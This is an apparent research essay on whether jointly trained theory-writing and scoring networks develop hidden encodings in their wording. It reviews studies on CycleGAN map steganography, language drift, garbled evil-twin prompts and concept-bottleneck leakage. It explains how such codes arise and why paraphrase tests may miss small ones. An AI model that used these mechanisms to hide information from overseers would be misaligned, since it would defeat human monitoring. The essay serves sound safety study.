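None of these experiments jointly trained a network that writes theories of many observations and a scorer that keeps learning from those theories. GFlowNet-EM trained its generator and scorer together, but its explanations had no everyday meaning. Natural language autoencoders produce readable text, but each text describes a single activation and should convey as much of it as possible, unlike a good theory, which should leave chance variation unexplained.

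The evidence still suggests that joint training doesn't inevitably produce a large code in the choice of words. Rewording the descriptions usually reduced performance only slightly, even though the setup should have helped a code develop. The autoencoder pair had a common starting point, and the scorer adapted at every step and received no information about the activation except the text.

A paraphrase test like Anthropic's could miss a small code. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. If the remaining error is spread evenly over them, eight hidden bits can reduce it by at most 0.3%, which is too little for such a test to detect. The reward for developing the code would be equally small, and random variation between descriptions would probably obscure it. In the seedling example, however, eight bits are enough to identify any three exceptions among twelve plants and raise the likelihood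 up to 64-fold. A theory sampler could therefore have a strong incentive to develop a code that would be too small to matter or be noticed in an autoencoder.

The two setups also differ in how strongly they discourage plain statements. A verbaliser can write descriptions of up to about 150 tokens in the open models and nearly 500 in the Claude versions, and its penalty keeps it close to a style that already uses several passages. It can therefore often state what the reconstructor needs openly. A theory sampler incurs a penalty for the length of each additional statement, which is why a code could score better than the open list of exceptions in the seedling example.

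These verbalisers also learned from rewards alone. Chalnev tried to use a continuous relaxation to pass gradients from the encoder back through the text, but hasn't got it to work. We therefore have no results from these systems on gradient feedback, which sped up communication in Havrylov and Titov's game.

The biggest difference may be the warm start, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit with avoiding immediate steganography. Scientist AI's Predictor wouldn't start from an existing language model, so it would have to learn what words mean from its own training data. If it hadn't done so before it began learning from the Explainer's statements, the runs that ended in garbled text would be a better guide to what might happen than the ones that stayed readable.

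## What happened in other systems where a writer and a reader were trained together?

Researchers had been training writers and readers together for about a decade before natural language autoencoders appeared. In several of the earlier systems, the writer's output was something people could already interpret, such as a map, an English sentence or a few words from a film review, so we can check whether the message kept its ordinary meaning.

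### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN is a method for turning one kind of image into another without matched pairs to learn from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, *F*, draws a map from a photograph, and another, *G*, draws a photograph from a map. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes *F* to draw maps that look genuine. The rest of the loss is

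$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

where *x* is a photograph and *y* is a map. The first term is large if the photograph that *G* rebuilds from the map differs from the original.

These demands conflict because a map contains less information than a photograph. Places with different roof colours and trees can have the same map, so *G* would have to guess such details from an ordinary map, and every wrong guess would raise the loss. Yet the rebuilt photographs were nearly identical to the originals. One reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that roof as plain grey.

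Chu and colleagues found that *F* had put the missing detail into faint, fine-grained variations in the map's pixels. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had much less effect. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

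This is the image equivalent of rewording a theory. The map's overt meaning stays the same but the reader's output degrades sharply, which meets both parts of the definition of a hidden encoding. The reader also adapted to the code. Chu and colleagues could make *G* produce almost any photograph by adding a faint pattern to an unrelated map, and the longer the networks had trained, the fainter the pattern could be.

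The objective *J* helps to explain why. The reconstruction loss corresponds to the log-likelihood, and the discriminators act much like the term KL(*q(T)* ‖ *P(T)*), which a code can satisfy. No term in the loss penalizes the information that a map carries about its particular photograph, so each extra detail that *G* recovers reduces the loss.

Information is easier to hide in pixels than in words, because pixel values vary almost continuously and gradients can pass directly through them. Chu and colleagues suggested adding an extra channel to the map to hold the missing detail openly, but had not yet tried it. The equivalent for theories would be a list of exceptions that doesn't count toward the theory's length, which would defeat the purpose of a length penalty.

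### Translating through English

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) studied a pair of translation models that communicated in English. The first translated French image captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. In joint training, the second model learned to predict the correct German from whatever the first had written, and the first got a higher reward when the second assigned a higher probability to the correct German. This setup is close to a sampler and a scorer, with the English as the theory and the German as the data.

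The basic reward did not depend on the quality of the English, but the dataset included correct English captions. Lee and colleagues measured how far the models had moved away from these captions using BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. The language model in the table was trained on Wikipedia text.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
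| Only the second model learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a language-model reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, with language-model and image rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training both models raised the German score by only 2.1 points compared with training just the second, and it lowered the English score by nearly 15 points. This movement away from human language is called language drift.

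Some of the drift was clearly a private code, like "vigorous" in the seedling example. In one run, the first model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the correct English contained "child." In the examples Lee and colleagues print, the second model translated these captions using *Kind*, the German for "child." They found nothing in the training data that connected the two words. "Punk" was presumably rare in the talks, so the second model would have had little to unlearn. As with the swap of "red" and "white," the objective favoured neither "punk" nor "child."

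Much of the remaining drift was probably damage to the English. The language-model reward, which favored more probable English, improved both the English and the German. If the garbled messages had been an efficient code, discouraging them should have made the German worse.

The language-model reward mainly improved grammar. Lee and colleagues measured how often the first model's words matched a human translator's on a separate set of talks. The rate rose from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the," barely changed for nouns (38% to 39%), and fell from 32% to 21% for adjectives. The model could now write "a old man in a jacket" where the correct caption said the jacket was black. Substitutions like "punk" became less common but still occurred.

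Lee and colleagues then added a reward for how well the English matched the captioned image, as scored by a model pretrained on images and human captions. With both rewards, they no longer saw such substitutions. The resulting English was closer to the correct captions, even though the language model assigned it a slightly lower probability than the English produced with the language-model reward alone. This supports Havrylov and Titov's warning about relying on a language prior to preserve meanings.

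### Fluent sentences that only the partner understands

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used a game in which a speaker describes one of two similar cartoon scenes and a listener must pick the right one. The paper distinguishes three kinds of language drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar, as when one speaker produced "it is camping camping." In semantic drift, words stop matching what they describe, as when another speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the listener interprets a message differently from how a person would.

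They tested each speaker with human listeners and with the listener it had trained with. The results below are for the harder pairs of scenes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Speaker | Training partner | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Invents its own language | 98% | 50% |
| Pretrained on captions, then rewarded | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Chooses among 20 captions from a frozen model | 92% | 81% |
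| The same, but also predicts how a listener will respond | 83% | 86% |

The KL penalty halved the gap between the partner and the human listeners. Freezing the caption model kept the sentences mostly grammatical, but a gap of 11 points remained because the speaker could still choose which caption to send. The last speaker had no gap, so joint training doesn't always produce one.

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues had a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. They then varied which parts of the two networks could learn from the game.

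| What the speaker's reward could change | Training partner | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also how the speaker processes images | 92% | 90% |
| Also how the listener processes images | 96% | 88% |

In one test, the speaker chose the sentence "Mike has a hat," which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess at the right scene, but the listener trained with the speaker picked it. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two models might have come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or for the scene with darker pixels.

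This is the closest match to a hidden encoding in a theory. A language prior would not score the sentence as unusual, and a fact-checker would find nothing false in it. A human reader would understand it but not know why the listener chose that scene. The information is in the speaker's choice of sentence, as with the remark about the greenhouse door.

Part of the gap might have arisen without a hidden encoding. A listener whose image network keeps learning may get better at recognising what is in a scene. The fall in human accuracy from 92% to 88% is also small. If Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements for each of these speakers, as they did in the main comparison, chance could account for much of it. But better recognition can't explain how the listener chose the right scene from a sentence that was equally true of both.

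### An explainer and its reader

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained an explainer to pick a few words from a text so that a reader could work out a classifier's prediction for that text. They trained the explainer and the reader together, with gradients passing through the choice of words.

Treviso and Martins recognised that such a pair could settle on a trivial protocol, in which meaningless words stand for the classifier's answers, and took several precautions. They banned 127 very common words, such as "the." During training, they showed the explainer the classifier's prediction at most 20% of the time. They added a loss that pulled the explainer's internal state towards the classifier's, so that the chosen words would reflect how the classifier reached its prediction. They also kept the reader simple, because a more powerful one might succeed even with bad explanations.

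These precautions seemed to work on film reviews, which the classifier labelled as positive or negative. Given fewer than three words on average, the trained reader matched the classifier's prediction 98.5% of the time, and people matched it 96.75%.

They worked much less well on pairs of sentences, where the classifier had to decide whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reader got the whole second sentence and about three words from the first. The trained reader matched the classifier 93.5% of the time, but people matched it only 58% of the time. When people used three other explainers for the same classifier, none of which had been trained with a reader, they matched it between 65.75% and 72.5% of the time.

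Treviso and Martins also checked for trivial protocols by measuring how varied the explainer's word choices were. On the film reviews, its choices were about as varied as picking evenly from 66 words, compared with about 670 for a standard explainer based on the classifier's attention. On the sentence pairs, the two explainers' choices were about equally varied. The check therefore pointed to a possible trivial protocol on the film reviews, where people understood the explanations, but not on the sentence pairs, where they often didn't. Variety is an unreliable sign of a code because an explainer can repeat words like "good" and "bad" with their ordinary meanings, and a code can use a large vocabulary.

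The explanations for the sentence pairs were probably partly a code, although nobody tested this by changing the words. The trained reader matched the classifier's prediction on 80.7% of validation data when the explainer never saw that prediction in training, and on 93.4% when the explainer saw it up to a fifth of the time. Seeing the prediction could also help an explainer choose better evidence, but that should have helped people too.

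### Summaries of what users want

In a more recent system, the writer produces a summary that is closer to a theory of many observations. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries*, trained one language model to summarise what a user likes and another to predict the user's choices from the summary. The summariser reads a few of the user's past choices between two chatbot answers and writes fewer than 50 words. The predictor, a reward model with separate weights, uses the summary to estimate which of two new answers the user will prefer. The summariser's reward rises with the probability the predictor gives to the user's actual choice. Both models update at every step, and a KL penalty restrains the summariser.

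In a synthetic test where each user preferred either cats or dogs, an untrained summariser sometimes wrote about the user's taste for "short, factual information" instead. After training, a typical summary described the user as interested in cats and not in dogs. The training signal had led the summariser to state explicitly the preference that the predictor needed.

Other models could also use the summaries. Nam and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots, by giving summaries to models that were not involved in the training. The table shows how often these models correctly predicted which answer a user preferred.

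| Outside model and type of conversation | Without summary | With summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, controversial topics | 52.2% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, new users | 65.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1, controversial topics | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.1, new users | 74.35% | 74.35% |

The summaries also helped GPT-4o write answers. A reward model given users' stated preferences scored the answers written with a summary higher 66% of the time. A later version of the paper, *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, reports 72%.

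So the summaries contained at least some plain information. But Nam and colleagues compared them with having no summary, and an untrained summariser might have helped GPT-4o just as much. On PRISM, training the summariser raised their own predictor's accuracy only from 61.3% to 62.9%, so a hidden code could have added little to it.

Nam and colleagues also ran a test with two groups of synthetic users, one that valued helpfulness most and one that valued honesty, which would have been a better place to look for a hidden encoding. Training the summariser raised accuracy from 59.9% to 69.4%, about the same as telling the predictor which group the user belonged to (69.0%). Identifying the group takes only one bit, which a summary could convey through its choice of words, without stating the preference. They report no transfer results for this test, and the summaries they print come from other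 datasets, so we don't know whether these summaries stated the preference in plain words.

### What the coded cases have in common

In each case where a code probably developed, the writer had access to what the reader had to predict. The map-drawing network started from the photograph, the speaker knew which scene was the target, and the explainer sometimes saw the classifier's answer. The French caption largely determined the German one. But Nam and colleagues' summariser never saw the choice that the predictor would be tested on. It could have developed a private word for a type of user, but it could not encode the user's choice in a particular test.

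A theory sampler that is scored on the same notebook it read is in the same position as the writers that developed codes. If the grower showed the sampler only half the seedlings and had the scorer predict the other half, the sampler couldn't encode which unseen plants were exceptions. It could still use private wording for a pattern that appeared in both halves.

The safeguards in these cases mostly constrained the form of the message. Discriminators required maps to look like maps, a language model rewarded probable English, and Treviso and Martins banned common words. A writer and reader could still share a code even when every sentence had to be a true caption written by a person. Lee and colleagues' image reward instead compared the message with what it was supposed to describe, using a model that didn't learn from the writer and reader.

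A code was also most useful where a plain message left something out. An ordinary map doesn't show roof colours, and "Mike has a hat" doesn't distinguish two scenes in which he has one. ("Punk" is an exception, since "child" would have worked just as well.) The Explanation Game offers the best comparison, because it used the same method and precautions on both tasks. People did almost as well as the trained reader at telling whether a review was positive, which a few ordinary words are usually enough to show. They did far worse than the trained reader at telling how two sentences were related, which three words from one of them often can't show. The three seedlings that the red-light theory leaves unexplained are more like the sentence pairs than the reviews.

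## Does freezing the scorer prevent it?

Freezing the scorer stops the two networks from learning a hidden encoding together, but the sampler can still find wordings that the scorer already responds to for reasons other than their meaning.

Freezing the scorer stops it from learning from the sampler's theories, which breaks the feedback loop that turned a 55% tilt toward one wording into a code. If the frozen scorer gives both wordings the same score, the tilt doesn't raise the score and is slightly penalized for departing from the prior, so training removes it.

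Most of the codes in the seedling examples fail because a scorer that has never seen the sampler's theories hasn't learned to connect a green greenhouse door with seedling 3, or to read three exceptions from the last digits of 1.30117.

### Differences the scorer already makes

No neural scorer is likely to give exactly the same likelihood to every text with the same overt meaning. One measure of the spread, for an overt meaning *m* and data *D*, is the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods:

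$$\sigma_m(D) = \mathrm{SD}_{T \sim P(T \mid m)}\big[\log s(D \mid T)\big]$$

where *T* runs over the texts that mean *m*, weighted by their prior probability.

Because of this spread, a sampler that matches the posterior favors some wordings over others. Suppose two wordings are equally probable, and one leftover seedling is tall in half of the trays. After "Seedlings grow taller under red light," the frozen scorer gives the leftover a two-thirds chance of being tall, perhaps because "seedlings grow taller" tends to come before tall plants in gardening books. After "Red light makes seedlings taller," it gives a one-third chance. The first wording then has twice the likelihood of the second when the leftover is tall, and half the likelihood when it is short.

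| Sampler | Use of the first wording when the leftover is tall | Information in the wording | Average log-likelihood of the leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 50% | 0 bits | −1.08 |
| β = 1 | 66.7% | 0.08 bits | −0.92 |
| β = 0.5 | 80% | 0.28 bits | −0.78 |
| β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.99 bits | −0.59 |

This is a hidden encoding, and it appears even at β = 1. But a frozen scorer limits how much the encoding can raise the log-likelihood. At β = 0.1 the wording reveals almost everything about the leftover, yet the scorer still gives only a two-thirds chance, so the log-likelihood can't rise above −0.58. In joint training, the scorer would learn to rely on the wording, and the log-likelihood would approach zero.

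Differences between synonyms nearly always depend on the data in this way. A scorer's probabilities for all possible results add up to one, so a wording that makes some results more probable must make others less probable. A language model is an exception because it also gives some probability to texts that aren't seedling records. Formal phrasing might shift probability from those texts to neat tables of results, which would raise the likelihood of every tray. A sampler that wrote formally for this reason would convey nothing about the plants.

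Real theories have far more than two wordings. If their log-likelihoods follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the sampler's choices score on average σ²/β above a typical wording, measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). With a standard deviation of two bits, the advantage is 2.8 bits at β = 1 and 5.5 bits at β = 0.5, the latter a factor of 47 in likelihood. Anyone who compared such a score with that of a rival theory in an ordinary wording could easily favour the wrong theory. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, that language models trained on an imperfect reward end up further from the ideal as the error in the reward grows and as the KL penalty shrinks.

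### Describing pictures to a frozen image generator

*De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to describe a picture in 75 tokens, from which a frozen image generator tried to rebuild the picture. The network was trained without human captions, using gradients passed from the generator back through the text by continuous relaxation. Wei and colleagues froze the generator because they worried that a jointly trained pair would settle on a "cipher code" that only the generator could decipher.

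The descriptions, which Wei and colleagues call scrambled captions, are hard to read but mostly relevant. The training did not reward grammar. The caption for a photograph of a dog asleep in a street includes "creamy labrador retriever lying lying resting" and fused fragments such as "landsapiccinemageneric."

Other models could use these descriptions. When Stable Diffusion, a different image generator, rebuilt pictures from them, the results scored 6.43 on FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). Pictures rebuilt from human captions scored 8.08. The advantage wasn't only due to length, since descriptions of 15 tokens still scored 7.42.

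Wei and colleagues also compared their text with text from two earlier systems, LQAE and SPAE, which trained the writer and reader jointly. In this test, a language model read the text for one labelled picture from each of five classes and then had to name the class of a new picture.

| System | Reader during training | Language model in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQAE | Learns jointly | GPT-3.5 | 45.9% |
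| SPAE | Learns jointly | PaLM 2-L | 67.0% |
| De-Diffusion | Frozen | PaLM 2-L | 97.0% |
| De-Diffusion, image network trained from scratch | Frozen | PaLM 2-L | 72.2% |

De-Diffusion's 30-point lead over SPAE exaggerates the benefit of freezing. De-Diffusion normally uses an image network pretrained on a huge collection of pictures, and without it the lead falls to about five points. The two systems also differ in other ways, so even those five points may not come from freezing.

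A reader could also misunderstand some details in the text. The description of the dog includes the word "milan," and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote about "a bustling street in Milan" when given that description. The human caption mentions only a dog, a street and a bicycle. The word may be there because it makes the generator draw the right kind of walls and paving. If so, ChatGPT-3.5 mistook a hint about style for a claim about the place.

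A more powerful text-writing network may also find more of these quirks. When Wei and colleagues deepened theirs from five layers to nine, accuracy on the classification test fell from 97.0% to 93.1%. They suggest that a network that is too deep can overfit to its particular generator.

### Nonsense that a language model finds informative

In De-Diffusion the frozen reader produced pictures. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used a language model instead. Their setup is almost exactly a search for theories with a frozen scorer and no prior. They took 100 ordinary prompts and had Vicuna-7B write 100 documents in response to each. For each set of documents, they then searched for a new prompt that would make the documents as probable as possible under Vicuna, changing one token at a time with gradients as a guide.

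For "Name two ways to aerate soil," the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno." GPT-4 tried to guess the prompt from the documents and suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" The garbled prompt reproduced the original's effect on Vicuna better, with a KL divergence of 3.7 against 19.4. Across all 100 prompts, the best version of the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made the prompts more fluent, and they still beat GPT-4's guess 81% of the time.

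Some of this advantage comes from ordinary meaning, since *két* is Hungarian for "two," which GPT-4's guess left out. But the odd fragments mattered too. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a blank, the effect was generally larger for garbled prompts than for the originals.

The original prompt still scored higher than the garbled one almost every time. Vicuna wrote the documents from the original prompt, and no other text can make a model's own output more probable on average. This guarantee doesn't apply to real data such as the seedlings' heights, which no model generated from a sentence about red light. Where the plain theory leaves something out, a garbled one could score higher.

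A prior that favours short theories may even encourage garbling. Melamed and colleagues propose adding a length penalty to their search, to find short prompts that work like long ones. In the seedling example, openly listing three exceptions adds about ten bits to the penalty. A telegraphic mixture of languages might convey the same list to a frozen language model with a smaller penalty. A prior based on natural text would discourage garbling, though the 81% result shows that it would have to be fairly strong.

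Averaging the scores of several frozen scorers should help, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that combining rewards this way reduces the harm from their errors. But averaging cancels only the quirks that the scorers don't share. Melamed and colleagues gave prompts found with Vicuna to other models, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The share of prompts that got the top rating was 71% for Vicuna-7B, 75% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku. Because such prompts can work across models, a language model used as the outside reader in a test for hidden encodings might understand a text that no person could.

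Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, found a more extreme mismatch between a prompt's apparent meaning and its effect, though their prompts were lists of vectors rather than text. They trained the vectors, which GPT-2 received in place of words, then translated each one into the nearest word. They could make a prompt that classified film reviews while its nearest words gave instructions for an unrelated task. On four of their five tasks, the words matched an arbitrarily chosen text by at least 94%, and accuracy fell by no more than about 2%. The mismatch was worse in larger models.

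When a sampler learns through continuous relaxation, the scorer may receive blends of words during training. A blend could carry information that disappears when someone prints the nearest words. Developers can prevent this by passing only whole words to the scorer, as Havrylov and Titov did. Wei and colleagues instead made the blends gradually more like single words during training.

Later results suggest that models still understand text that people can't. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) rewrote the background passages for questions into strings that look like noise. Open and commercial models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on another. But models may process such text differently from natural text. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) describes earlier research in which machine-generated prompts often took different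 paths through a model's layers than comparable natural text did. These experiments used different tasks and measures from the 2023 work and predate the models of 2026, so they can't show whether the effect is shrinking.

### A person as the frozen scorer

A human judge doesn't respond to "Argaacter." In *Learning the prior* (2020), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a method in which human judgement supplies both the prior and the likelihood. The problem he wanted to solve was that a neural network trained on past data may generalise to new cases in ways no person would endorse. A person might do better, but can't read billions of examples. His answer is to search for *Z*, a few pages of background material, that maximises

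$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log f(y \mid x, Z)$$

Here *x* is a question from the data set and *y* is its known answer. *Prior(Z)* is how plausible a person finds the material *Z*, and *f(y | x, Z)* is the probability she would assign to the answer if she assumed *Z* was true. In the seedling example, a horticulturist would read "Red light makes seedlings taller" and estimate separately for each plant how likely it is to be tall. The best *Z* is the theory that most helps her predict the results.

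In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes explains the idea with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky," which fits the labelled photographs perfectly. People would find the description "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" far more plausible, and could use it to label the new photographs correctly.

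Nobody could make all these judgements by hand, so a network has to imitate them. This network isn't strictly frozen, because it keeps training on human answers about whatever *Z* the search has reached, but it learns to match those answers, not the data. Suppose the search starts to favour "young plants" when a leftover is tall. A scorer trained on the results would learn the association, but a network trained on the horticulturist's answers would learn that she gives the same probability for "young plants" and "seedlings." Christiano argues in the comments that *Z* will therefore stay readable, since its only purpose is to help a person make predictions.

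The argument applies to the horticulturist herself, and the imitation only approximates her. A reader asked Christiano whether an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a network fail), and he said it would, for the same reason as existing classifiers. He also agreed that training on a random sample of questions guarantees only good average quality and can miss very rare failures. Searching over texts makes this worse, because the search looks for whatever the network scores highly, including texts whose scores are mistakenly high. Asking the horticulturist about each of these texts would correct the error, but the search can produce new texts much faster than she can judge them.

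Barnes considers it unreasonable to ask people for probabilities directly. She suggests asking them which of two theories or answers is more likely, and fitting the networks to these comparisons. That makes the task easier, but the resulting scores have no guaranteed scale in bits, so it would be hard to tell whether the effective prior weight was 1 or 0.1.

Human judgement also limits what a theory can contain. Barnes doubts that words can efficiently convey everything a network knows about images, and is even less sure how to explain protein folding to a person. *Z* could instead be a neural network with written labels on its parts. But if a part that detects snow were labelled "husky", *Z* would predict the labelled photographs just as well as it would with a correct label, which brings back the original problem. The person judging *Z* would have to notice that the "husky" part ignores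 ears and fur.

For theories too long for anyone to read, Christiano suggests having two AI systems debate what the theory implies, citing short passages for a human judge. He later said that a theory *Z* good enough to compete with ordinary training might have to look a lot like a network's weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later overview, treats the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan.

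### What a frozen scorer can't learn

Bengio and colleagues want the scorer to improve by learning from theories. They compare a theory to the rules of Go, which fit on one page, and the inference machine to a strong player, which needs a large network and many practice games. The rules can generate as many games as the player needs. Theories could supply practice data in the same way, so they expect the inference machine's accuracy to be limited only by computing power, not by the supply of real data.

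A frozen scorer is no longer trained, so it will be best at scoring theories that resemble the ones it was trained on, and the sampler will avoid correct theories that require unfamiliar calculations. This may be acceptable for uses such as comparing existing scientific theories, which Bengio and colleagues want the system to consider anyway, but it is a serious drawback in a system meant to discover new theories.

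New concepts are especially difficult for a frozen scorer. Suppose the sampler finds that heights depend on "shade debt," a quantity that grows with each hour in the shade and shrinks with each hour under a lamp. A frozen language model has never seen the term. The model could still use it if the theory defined it in familiar words, but the prior would penalize every such theory for the extra words. A 60-bit definition would divide the prior of each theory that uses the term by 2⁶⁰.

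Some concepts might not have a short definition. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, built a system that writes its theories as small programs, using basic operations that it learns and a shared network carries out. A scorer frozen before the system learned these operations could not be used to work out what such a program predicts.

### Long freezes with audited updates

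A compromise is to freeze the scorer for long periods and check each new version before using it. Infrequent updates alone would not prevent a code, because each update on the sampler's latest theories adds a round to the feedback loop. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, five unchecked updates would produce a nearly perfect code.

Freezing the scorer lets developers inspect it between rounds. In that example, the two wordings' scores would differ by 0.29 bits in the first updated scorer, then by 0.58, 1.2 and 2.3 bits in the next three. Auditors who could detect a one-bit difference would catch the code at the third update, when the sampler was using the favoured wording in only 69% of the relevant theories. They could then reject the update and keep the previous scorer.

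To decide where to look, the auditors could score the same theories with the old and new versions of the scorer and examine those whose likelihood rose most. A rise might come from a code or from a better understanding of what the theory implies. To tell these apart, the auditors could give the theory to a horticulturist, along with written definitions of any new terms, and see whether she can make the improved predictions too. Once "shade debt" had passed this test, the developers could add its definition to a public glossary and train the next scorer on it, so that later theories could use the term without defining it again.

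This check works only when a person can follow the reasoning. If the new scorer has become better at a calculation that would take the horticulturist years, she won't be able to reproduce its predictions even though the theory contains no code. The auditors would then have to choose between rejecting a real improvement and accepting one they can't explain.

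## Does training the scorer separately prevent it?

Training the scorer separately breaks the feedback loop, just as freezing the scorer does, because it is never trained on this sampler's theories. Unlike a frozen scorer, it can keep improving by training on other material, such as horticulture journals. However, the sampler can still search for wordings that the scorer already responds to.

### What has to be separate

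Developers can separate the two networks in three ways, and each closes a different route to a code.

| What is separate | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An update to the sampler directly changes the scorer | The scorer learns the code from the sampler's theories |
| Training data | The scorer learns this sampler's habits | The sampler finds wordings that the scorer already responds to |
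| Base model | Both networks start with the same unnoticed associations | The scorer learns the code from the sampler's theories |

Separate weights do the least to prevent hidden encodings. Both the natural language autoencoders and the translation models that turned "child" into "punk" had separate weights. Using a separate base model removes the common starting point that made subliminal learning so strong, but two unrelated networks can still develop a code if one keeps learning from the other.

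Separate training data matters most, but it is hard to guarantee. If the scorer once trained jointly with an older sampler and the two developed a code, a new sampler could discover that code through the scorer's scores, even if the scorer never trained on the new sampler's theories. A shared code could also arise if the sampler's theories end up on web pages that developers later use to train the scorer.

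### Concept bottleneck models

The best controlled comparison of joint and separate training comes from image recognition. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues studied systems that predict in two steps. In their bird experiment, one network looks at a photograph and estimates whether the bird has each of 112 attributes, such as a particular wing colour. A second network receives only those estimates and predicts which of 200 species the bird belongs to. The attributes, called concepts, correspond to the theory. The first network corresponds to the sampler and the second to the scorer. Unlike theories, the concepts come with correct answers, because people had labelled them.

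Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the pair. In independent training, the second network learns from the human labels and receives the first network's estimates only when both are in use. In sequential training, the first network learns the concepts and then stays fixed while the second learns from its estimates. In joint training, both learn at once, and the loss is the error on the species plus λ times the error on the concepts.

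Joint training gave the lowest species error, at 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. The average error on individual concepts was almost the same (3.1% for joint training and 3.4% for the others), so there was no obvious sign of a problem in the concept estimates.

A better check is to replace the estimated concepts with their true values, which should help a network that uses the concepts as intended. In a second experiment, on knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected all ten concepts, and independent training then gave the best results. A joint model with a low λ got slightly worse after the corrections, so it had probably been relying on something in the estimates other than the concepts.

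Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as *I(y; ĉ | c)*, the information that the estimates *ĉ* carry about the label *y* beyond what the yes-or-no concepts *c* provide. This measure has the same form as the first part of the definition of a hidden encoding.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested models that used only one concept. Joint models predicted far better than a network given the concept's true value, while independent and sequential models did about as well as that network. This suggested that sequential training was safe, since it rewards the first network only for conveying the concept.

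Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that separate training isn't enough to prevent hidden encodings. They trained one network to estimate whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five, using only images of other digits, so the correct answer was always no. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones from those two estimates. Since the correct answers were the same for every image, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

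Information leaks because each estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much the image looks like a four. A nine may get a higher value than a zero even though neither is a four. Training did not reward the first network for passing on this difference, but the second network could learn to use it. In another test, the true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy on the final task, while the sequential model reached 95.9%. Accuracy fell to 89.5% when Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed the estimates into the range from 0 to 1, so the amount of leakage depends on design details.

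So theories can contain a hidden encoding even if the sampler was never rewarded for writing one. Suppose the developers finish training a sampler and then train a scorer on its theories. If the sampler's wording happens to correlate with the data, as with "sprouts" and colder greenhouses, the scorer can learn to use that correlation.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the bird experiment and added models whose second network accepts only yes-or-no concepts. In those models, the two networks learn independently of each other, both from human labels.

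| Training | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Independent, yes-or-no concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| The same, with each concept predicted from earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with the lowest λ got all the concepts right for only one photograph in a thousand, yet it named the species correctly 82% of the time. Its concept estimates had largely become a hidden encoding. When Havasi and colleagues supplied the true concepts, the sequential and joint models quickly got worse, while the independent and yes-or-no models improved.

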